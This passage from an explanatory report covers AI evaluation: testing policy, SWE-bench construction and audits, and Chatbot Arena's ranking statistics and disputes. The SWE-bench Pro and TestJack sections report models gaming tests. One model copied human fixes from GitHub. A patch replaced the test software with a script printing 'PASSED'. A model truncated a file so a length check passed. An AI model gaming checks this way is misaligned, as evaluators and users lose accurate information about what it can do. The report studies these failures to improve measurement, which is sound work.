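The incidents also strengthen the case for oversight that begins before release. The Future of Life Institute's bill would require a test before use, and Amodei's embedded evaluators could watch a model during development. The CAISI evaluation that OpenAI proposes would come later, although OpenAI's blueprint also calls for periodic outside assessments of capable models in internal use. The six-monthly risk reports in Anthropic's framework would cover in-house models substantially riskier than the released ones, but six months is a long time at the current pace of releases.

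### What the public wants

Polls tend to show support for mandatory testing, but the results depend heavily on the wording. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for serious dangers. While the bill was pending, its sponsor, the Center for AI Safety, commissioned a poll that asked Californians about a proposal to require companies to test AI models for safety risks, and 77% supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll whose question described a new state agency, large fines for small start-ups that didn't follow bureaucrats' orders, and companies leaving California with their jobs. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

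The first question mentioned a benefit but no drawbacks, and the second mentioned almost only drawbacks. People seem to like the idea of safety tests and dislike the idea of bureaucrats fining small firms, but the two polls don't measure how they would weigh one against the other.

More recent national polls measure worry about AI rather than support for specific policies. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Politicians can reasonably conclude that many voters would welcome stricter rules, but the polls don't show whether voters prefer a CAISI evaluation to a yearly audit, or would accept a month's delay for either.

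### Dangerous abilities and ordinary quality

Together, the arguments support mandatory testing of a small number of very capable models. Independent testers should check them for abilities that could cause mass harm, and some of these checks should start before the developer uses the model widely in-house. The government should be able to impose a temporary restriction, subject to quick court review. The case is weaker for models well behind the frontier, because testers have often already measured the same dangerous abilities in stronger models.

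The case for mandatory testing is weaker still if the government would be testing the quality of every model. If a model writes dull prose or clumsy code, the person who chose it bears most of the loss, and can usually notice the problem and switch to another. The harm is rarely permanent and doesn't involve attacks on other people's computers. The reasons for overriding a developer's judgement about biological weapons therefore mostly don't apply to its judgement about prose style.

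Officials would also have to decide what quality means. A novelist, an accountant and a radiologist want different things from a model, and a single pass mark would push developers towards whatever the official test measured. The makers of thousands of small products would have to pay for testing, including many who add only a little to someone else's model. Where a bad answer could injure someone, as in medicine, it makes more sense to regulate that use than to test every general-purpose model for it.

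Buyers still need reliable information about quality, which a safety mandate won't provide. A programmer choosing a model, for example, needs a comparison based on real software problems.

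## SWE-bench Verified: how a coding benchmark is built, scored and checked

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, mostly bug reports, which a model has to solve by changing the project's code. OpenAI published it in August 2024 with the original SWE-bench team, and developers of frontier models soon routinely included it in their results tables. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because of faulty tests and contamination. Several of its successors turned out to have similar faults.

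### One task from bug report to score

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces one of the tasks, which concerns Django, a popular Python toolkit for building websites. A user reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. Django checked each username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, in which the brackets contain the permitted characters. The dollar sign was meant to mark the end of the name, but in Python it also matches just before a final newline, so these usernames passed the check.

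The model receives the bug report and a copy of Django from before the repair. It doesn't see the tests that will decide its score. A correct change replaces the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. The pattern occurs twice, once for names in basic Latin letters and once for names in any alphabet, so a complete repair changes two lines. The model's edits form a patch, a list of lines to remove and add.

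The harness applies the patch to the old code and runs the two groups of tests described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass after the repair. For the username bug, such a test can submit a name ending in a newline and check that Django rejects it. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human repair, and they catch a patch that breaks something else, such as one that makes Django reject ordinary names.

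The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes. If the tests cover both patterns and the model repairs just one, it gets no credit. The final score is the percentage of tasks solved, so each task is worth 0.2 percentage points.

### How 90,000 code changes became 500 tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. A pull request is a proposed change that maintainers review before merging it into the main code. The researchers kept merged requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They ran those tests before and after each human repair, and dropped any task that had installation errors or lacked a "fail-to-pass" test, meaning one that failed before the repair and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, and the human repairs changed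 about 33 lines on average. Claude 2, the best model they tried, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Some of the tasks were unfair. In one, a user pointed out that a setting called `copy` had no effect. To pass, a model had to add a warning with the exact wording the project's developers chose later, in a discussion the model couldn't see.

OpenAI therefore hired 93 Python developers to check 1,699 of the tasks. For each task, three developers independently rated the description and the tests from 0 to 3 for severity of problems. OpenAI discarded the task if any of them gave a 2 or 3 or reported another major fault. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI selected 500 of these, keeping as many as it could of the tasks that would take a person more than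 an hour and choosing the rest at random.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new set had fewer long tasks, which explains part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark had underestimated the models.

The selection also narrowed what the benchmark measures, because clear descriptions and ready-made tests are more common for small repairs. Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) found that nearly half of the tasks come from Django and over 80% from five projects. The benchmark's reviewers had estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour. Half of the tasks date from 2020 or earlier. Scores may therefore be of little relevance to other kinds of work, such as writing new features for a phone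 app in a language other than Python.

### Harness, attempts and spending

A model searches files, makes edits and runs commands through a part of the harness that many papers call a scaffold. The scaffold can matter as much as the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

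The public leaderboard has even larger differences. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found nine harnesses that teams had used with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These entries solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points, although some teams presumably put more work into their entries. The order of the harnesses also changed from one model to another, so a reader can't correct for the harness by subtracting a fixed number of points.

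The memory and processing power available during a test can also affect the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model with the same harness scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no limits on either than under strict limits. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic suggests treating leads of less than 3 points with scepticism unless the testers have documented and matched the set-ups.

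Allowing several attempts at each task can nearly double a score. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early harness, reports six runs of GPT-4 on a 300-task version of SWE-bench. A single run solved 17.9% of the tasks on average, while 32.7% were solved in at least one of the six runs. A programmer with six patches would still have to work out which one was right, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use.

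A model's score also varies by chance from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked. A developer can therefore gain a few points without improving the model by running the benchmark several times and publishing the best result. Publishing the average of the runs instead avoids this problem.

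Spending limits have a larger effect when they are tight. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, gave a model short faulty programs to repair, with and without a cap on tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. The cap cut average use from about 10,000 tokens per attempt to about 600, and the success rate fell from 73.5% to 53.5%. Telling the model about the cap did not help. The programs were much shorter than SWE-bench projects and the model was fairly small, so the effect may differ in size for larger models working on SWE-bench.

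SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, has an official budget version that limits each attempt to 50 model calls and $2.00, according to *Scrouting* (2026). When the calls run out, the harness submits whatever the model has written so far. A score under these limits measures something different from a score with no limit. *BeyondSWE* (2026), which tested several models on a wider range of coding tasks, found that higher spending did not reliably raise scores, partly because models wasted money on repeated searches and failed repairs.

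### How much a two-point lead means

Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%. If the tasks are a random sample of similar problems, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500, which is about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 points, so the model's true rate is probably between 76.5% and 83.5%.

A second model solves 410 tasks, or 82%. Because both models were tested on the same 500 tasks, comparing their results task by task can be much more precise than comparing scores from separate sets. With separate sets of 500 tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points, so a two-point lead would be weak evidence that the second model is better.

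Only tasks that one model solved and the other failed help show which model is better. Suppose the second model solved 12 tasks that the first failed, and the first solved 2 that the second failed. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time, so the second model's lead is probably real. If the split were 35 to 25, the scores would still be 82% and 80%, but equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Readers can't tell which case applies from a published table of percentages.

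The SWE-bench leaderboard publishes the result for every task, so Liu and colleagues could compare entries task by task. As of 30 July 2026, the top two entries on Verified had each solved 396 tasks. Their results differed on only 36 tasks, and each had solved 18 of those. The researchers then compared each of the top 30 entries with the one directly below it and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. They could distinguish entries ranked much further apart, which gave them two or three groups, depending on how strict the test was. A leaderboard of this kind can therefore show that a model belongs near the top, but the exact ranks there mean very little.

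### Faulty tests and memorised repairs

By early 2026 the best published score was 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test for pylint, a program that checks Python code, imported a function called `get_annotation`. The task's description never mentioned that name, so a model that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One mathematics task described a single bug, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three.

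OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass those without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and many of the tasks that models still fail would be broken. Other estimates are lower; Brand and Denain had put the share of invalid tasks at 5% to 10%.

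OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models over 15 turns about what they had memorized from each task. Given only the ID of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the bug report, the old and new patterns, and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled fixes from other tasks, and Opus quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

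Memorized code is especially useful when the tests are faulty. The tests for one Django task require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows that it used training data about a later version of Django that has the setting. A better programmer who had never seen that version would probably have failed.

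OpenAI gave examples but no estimate of how many points memory had added. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models saw only the text of a bug report and had to name the file containing the bug. They were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. Some of that gap could come from familiarity with famous projects rather than with the particular tasks.

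OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI still runs 484 of the 500 tasks, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Whether maintainers would accept the work

A patch can also pass the tests even though the project wouldn't want it. METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by AI models as if they were real pull requests, and published the results in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written a patch.

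Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 points below their benchmark scores on average. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

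Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a programmer could correct fairly quickly. Others broke different parts of the code or didn't solve the reported problem, even though they passed every test.

The study probably understates what a model can do with supervision, because the models had only one try, while a human contributor can revise a rejected patch. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. Still, the result shows that an 80% score doesn't mean a model can finish 80% of a project's open issues unaided.

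METR found less evidence of the opposite error, where the tests reject a patch that a maintainer would accept. It found only one case in a check of 27 tasks. OpenAI had looked at tasks that models kept failing, where such errors are more likely, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### SWE-bench Pro and its repairs

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The tasks are longer than those in Verified, and each has a written list of requirements, which should make it rarer for the tests to check for behavior the task doesn't specify. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

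The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a critic who had audited 100 of its tasks published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. The most common problem was tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the tests required a wrong answer. The project's code treated the condition "is not one of" exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied the project's mistaken tests, so a model that got the condition right would fail.

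OpenAI did its own audit and largely agreed. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description asked for one space, but the hidden test expected two.

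Some models had also found the answers, because the test environment included the project's history of changes, which contained the human repair. For this reason, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index in June with a newer benchmark, DeepSWE. With that one change, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which had 73.

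In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (October 2026) published a repaired version of the benchmark. They fixed 391 tasks and removed 89, together two-thirds of the total. When they rewrote a task's instructions after an audit, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the answer had to solve it from the new text. They also blocked internet access, because in an earlier round a frontier model had copied the human-written fix from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks it was credited with solving. Only 237 of those successes remained once the researchers blocked the site.

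The old grading also gave full marks to a program that repaired nothing but replaced the Python software in the test environment with a script that printed "PASSED". V2 avoids this by applying each patch to a fresh copy of the project and grading it there.

These are some of the results on V2:

| Model | 51 hard tasks | All 642 tasks (95% interval) | Harness and reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
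| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 99.4% (98.4–99.8) | Claude Code, extra high |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92.2% | 99.1% (98.0–99.6) | Claude Code, high |
| Kimi K3 | 88.2% | 97.5% (96.0–98.5) | mini-swe-agent, maximum |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.2% | 96.9% (95.2–98.0) | Codex, high |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 95.5% (93.6–96.8) | Codex, extra high |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.8% | 94.9% (92.9–96.3) | mini-swe-agent, high |
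| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2% | 93.2% (91.4–94.9) | Claude Code, extra high |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 52.9% | 87.2% (84.4–89.6) | mini-swe-agent, high |

The full set was close to saturated when it came out. The hard tasks separate the models better, but there are so few of them that Opus 5's lead over Fable 5.1 amounts to three tasks. Larger gaps are more informative. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on the full set but nearly 30 points lower on the hard tasks, so Sonnet is probably the better choice for difficult programming work, at least in these harnesses.

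The repairs may have helped some models a little more than others. To find faulty tasks, the researchers ran Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task and looked for reasonable patches that had failed the tests. Tasks that were unfair only to other companies' models would have been harder to spot this way. But Kimi K3 finished ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so any such advantage was probably small.

### Fresh, broader and longer tasks

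Other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, try to avoid contamination by continually collecting recent issues, which a model is less likely to have seen in training. This doesn't solve the problem of unfair tests, because the new issues also come with tests written to check one particular repair. Scores from different months are also hard to compare, because the later tasks may be easier or harder.

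*SWE Atlas* (2026) uses three kinds of task instead of bug reports: answering questions about a large body of code, writing tests, and reorganising code without changing what it does. In results from May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 25% in Google's harness and 24% in a minimal one, a difference well within the margin of error.

DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon have longer tasks written from scratch, which should reduce contamination, at least until the tasks and solutions spread online. Their makers also designed new tests to avoid the weaknesses of tests inherited from pull requests. In October 2026, an audit called TestJack tried to determine, among other things, whether the new tests are better.

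### What TestJack found

TestJack is a program that looks for patches that pass a benchmark's tests but don't do what the task asked. An AI agent lists the requirements in the instructions and checks whether the patch misses any. For each suspected fault, it writes a new test, which counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the model's patch fails it. A second agent then checks that the instructions called for the tested behaviour, so that a patch doesn't fail just for differing from the reference solution.

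Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, applied this to 4,487 passing attempts by recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%:

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
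| SkillsBench (coding tasks) | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (two tasks) | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

In one DeepSWE task, a model had to produce a compressed file smaller than another. The test checked only the file's length, and the model cut off the end of the data, which left the file unreadable.

The headline figure of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which accounts for 1,240 of the refuted attempts. The figure for SWE-Marathon comes from only two tasks. Still, writing tests from scratch doesn't guarantee reliable results. Longer tasks have more requirements, so a fixed set of tests can miss more of them, which may be why the oldest benchmark in the table did best.

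The 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified is much lower than METR's figure of about half, but TestJack looks for code that does the wrong thing, while a maintainer may also reject working code that is badly written. For this benchmark, TestJack also used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than any in METR's study.

The corrected scores are not the models' true success rates. TestJack checks only attempts that passed, so it can lower a score but never raise one, and many of the failures on SWE-bench Pro were caused by flaws in the benchmark. The scores also depend on AI agents' judgements, some of which were probably borderline. A version of TestJack that saves work by reusing tests written for one patch on all the others for the same task refuted many more attempts, but the full version confirmed only about half of those refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague instructions.

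GPT-5.6 Sol's results are hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. In the TestJack study, it solved 51.4% of the original SWE-bench Pro at medium effort in a minimal harness. On V2, it solved 95.5% at extra-high effort in Codex. The tasks, effort and harness all changed, so how much each contributed to the 44-point difference is unknown.

### Choosing a model for programming

A high score on SWE-bench Verified or Pro is good evidence that a model can fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known projects. Most models that a programmer would consider can now do this, so the scores are more useful for ruling out weak models than for choosing between the leading ones.

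A programmer making that choice should first look for results with the harness and effort setting they plan to use. A company's best score at maximum effort is a poor guide to how well the model will perform on a cheaper subscription. The programmer should ignore leads of two or three points unless someone has compared the models task by task. When the lead is that small, price and speed may be better reasons to choose a model. A trial on bugs from the programmer's own project can also help, though Liu and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks will reliably reveal only gaps of about 17 points or more.

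The scores are much weaker evidence of how well a model designs a new system, works from vague instructions or writes code that colleagues can maintain. These benchmarks also don't measure the time people spend reading and correcting a patch. A team that reviews every change may be better off with a model that solves slightly fewer tasks but writes code that reviewers can accept quickly.

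## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by users' votes

A computer can run a program to see whether it works, but it can't easily tell whether a holiday plan or a letter of condolence is any good. On Chatbot Arena, the public judges instead. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the website in 2023, and it became the best-known leaderboard for chatbots. A company now runs it under the name Arena, which was previously LMArena.

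### From a vote to a score

A visitor types a request, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. LMArena counts only votes cast before the models' names appear, so visitors can't simply vote for their favourite company.

Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each chatbot a strength, written π, and assumes that:

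P(A beats B) = π(A) ÷ (π(A) + π(B))

If model A has a strength of 3 and model B has a strength of 2, A should win 60% of their contests. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

Arena converts the strengths into scores on a scale like the one in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. Leaving ties aside, a model with a lead of d points should win this share of the votes:

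share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a 10-point lead, 10^(−0.025) is 0.944, so the share is 1 ÷ 1.944, or about 51%. A 100-point lead gives 64%. Leads add up, so if A is 100 points ahead of B, and B is 100 points ahead of C, then A is 200 points ahead of C and should beat it about 76% of the time, even if users have never compared the two directly.

These are some of the scores for 16–22 November 2026, from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site. The last column applies the formula to them:

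| Place | Model | Score | Votes the top model should win against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 | 52% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 | 53% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | 1488 | 56% |
| 29 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1482 | 56% |

The model in 29th place should still win about 44% of its contests against the leader. The new Fable 5.2 had the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the leaderboard in February. Many visitors' requests may now be too easy to show much difference between such models.

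### Margins of error and tied ranks

Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes. If the model wins about half of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly 22 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 were effectively tied. Claude Fable 5 had a score of 1507, give or take 5 points, from 27,189 votes. Opus 4.6 had 1505, give or take 4, from 72,099 votes, according to IT之家.

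Since November 2025, Arena has published two kinds of rank. The raw rank puts the scores in order. The rank spread gives the best and worst places a model could have, given all the models' margins of error. Suppose model A's score interval runs from 1515 to 1525, B's from 1506 to 1518 and C's from 1496 to 1504. A and B overlap, so each could be first or second, and both have a spread of 1–2. C's interval lies entirely below theirs, so C can only be third.

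This method is a conservative way to rank one model above another. If two models' scores each have a margin of error of 5 points, their intervals overlap until the scores are 10 points apart, but a gap of about 7 points is already statistically significant if the errors are independent.

### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. If people chose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model that always wrote more than its rivals would gain about 70 points.

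LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind the site, introduced a correction called style control. While estimating the models' strengths, it also estimates how much each stylistic difference between the two answers affects votes. The differences it includes are length and the number of headings, bold passages and list items. The corrected score shows roughly how a model would do against rivals whose answers had the same length and format.

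The correction treats padding and useful detail the same way, so a model whose answers are longer because they cover more of what the user asked may lose points it deserved. The 2024 version also didn't measure features such as emojis or flattery.

Arena has since used the same approach for other biases. From March 2026 it turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests, and found that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left. They also tended to favour a model from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added both effects to the calculation in May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

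### Llama 4: one version ranked, another released

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick jumped to second place. Users were puzzled because they found it worse than models ranked below it, according to a 2025 news article, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered a slightly different version from the one it released to the public.

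In a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers themselves, and added the public version of Maverick to the leaderboard.

Surge AI, a company that sells data for training and testing models, says that when someone asked the tuned version what time it was, it replied with a long list of options, bold text and emojis, and never gave a simple answer. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes this remark as a warning about benchmarks in general.

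The votes for the tuned version may have been genuine, but people mistook its rank for that of the model they could download. Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score to appear at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is the same as the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

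### What "The Leaderboard Illusion" found

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problems went well beyond Llama 4. They analysed about 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of them worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

To find unreleased models, researchers collected about 5,800 contests from January to March 2025, including models' answers to questions about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about pictures, Meta had 43. They found none from universities. A developer could test many variants, publish the score of one and keep the rest secret, which is called selective disclosure.

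Some developers' models were also shown to voters far more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while the start-up Reka never got above 3.3%.

Each contest gives the developer a real user's request, and users later send similar ones. Of the requests that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer with many of this month's requests can therefore prepare for next month's.

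To see how much such data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model in the same way but with different shares of Arena data. They tested each against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of training data from Arena | Contests won on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
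| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model got much better at Arena's kind of request, but its general knowledge did not improve. Arena objected that the experiment doesn't measure the effect on human votes, because it used an AI judge and a fixed set of questions. The objection is fair, although ArenaHard results had tracked the real rankings closely. The true gain could be smaller than the experiment found, but there is probably some gain.

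The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the score it earned on older requests, while the mix of requests changes. English fell from over 80% of requests in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the order of all four. The Bradley-Terry formula rates each model's strength with a single number, so it works badly when models are good at different things and don't all face the same tasks.

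### Why the best of many tries looks too good

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that are all equally good, with a true score of 1400. After about 1,200 votes each, the standard error is 10 points, so about a third of the variants will score below 1390 or above 1410 by chance. The highest of 27 such scores is, on average, two standard errors above the true score. The top variant will therefore score about 1420, although it is no better than the other 26.

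The exaggeration grows with the number of tries and shrinks with the number of votes:

| Equally good variants | Average exaggeration, 1,200 votes each | Average exaggeration, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

Twenty points is a lot on a crowded leaderboard. In the November 2026 ranking, it would have moved the seventh model up to second.

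New votes correct the error. If Arena restarted the count after release, the exaggeration would disappear. If it added the new votes to the old ones, the exaggeration would shrink from 20 points to 10 after 1,200 new votes, and to 2 after 10,800.

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the gap was noise because the margins of error overlapped. Arena was right, since identical models tested this way would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer that can publish the higher score and hide the lower one benefits from this noise.

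### Arena's replies and the rules it changed

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. In its simulation, a developer gained about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table above. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much higher estimates, but they are inconsistent. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena pointed out in *Feedback on Figure 7* that such results depend on how much the researchers assume the variants differ.

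Arena also distinguished between picking a lucky variant and picking a better one. If 27 variants really differ in quality, a benchmark is supposed to help the developer choose the best. This defence is good when the developer releases that variant and its users want the same things as Arena's voters, but less convincing when a company uses the tests to learn what pleases voters and its smaller rivals have fewer chances to do the same.

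The two sides disagreed less than it seemed on some points. The paper described private testing as an unstated policy, while Arena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Those rules, from LMSYS, allowed anonymous tests with private results, but Arena accepted that it still needed to say explicitly that developers could test several variants. Arena also objected that the paper put open models at under 9% of the data, and said the real figure was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the paper's estimate to 38.6%, almost the same as Arena's.

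Willison was disappointed by Arena's first reply, in which Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. He thought this missed the main point, because a company that can hide its failures has a reason to keep trying until it gets a high score. The public also loses useful information about how often the company's attempts fail.

Arena has since changed several rules. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to contests between models that appear often, so that frequent exposure distorts the scores less. It now keeps a public list of retired models. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the model's release.

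After Anthropic brought back a modified Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, Arena recalculated its scores on four leaderboards, including the one for coding, using only votes from that date onwards.

Developers may still test several variants privately, within the limits of Arena's system, and only they get the results. Singh and colleagues wanted developers to be limited to about three variants at a time and every score to be published permanently. Regulators could also impose rules of this kind.

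### What voters miss

A vote records which answer someone liked, and people often can't tell whether an answer is true. Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, though it has a commercial interest in making public votes look bad, and some of the disagreement was presumably about taste. In one case, the winning answer included a made-up line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*, which shows how a confidently stated mistake can win when the voter doesn't look it up.

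Voters also choose the requests, and their interests aren't typical of AI users in general. Singh and colleagues noted that the site attracts many software developers. One set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. At the time, requests were limited to 12,000 characters, which ruled out questions about a long contract or report.

Arena launched an Expert leaderboard in November 2025 to filter out easy requests. It uses only the 5.5% of requests that need the most specialised reasoning, and Arena found that it separates the models more clearly. Other leaderboards cover fields such as law, medicine and mathematics. A lawyer should probably look at the legal leaderboard before the overall ranking, although it has fewer votes and so wider margins of error.

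For longer tasks, Arena has partly moved away from votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, has models do practical jobs with software tools. It rates them by signs such as whether the user downloads the resulting file or has to ask again. Until 30 September, one of these measures gave models credit for fixing a mistake after a user's correction, so a model that got everything right the first time received none on that measure.

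In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures how often a model acts without permission, attributes something to the wrong source or falsely claims to have finished a job. A voter comparing two pleasant answers could easily overlook these faults. OpenAI had several models near the top of the first version, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

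Arena's other leaderboards include several for pictures, where a vote raises different questions about what people are judging.

### How many fake votes it would take

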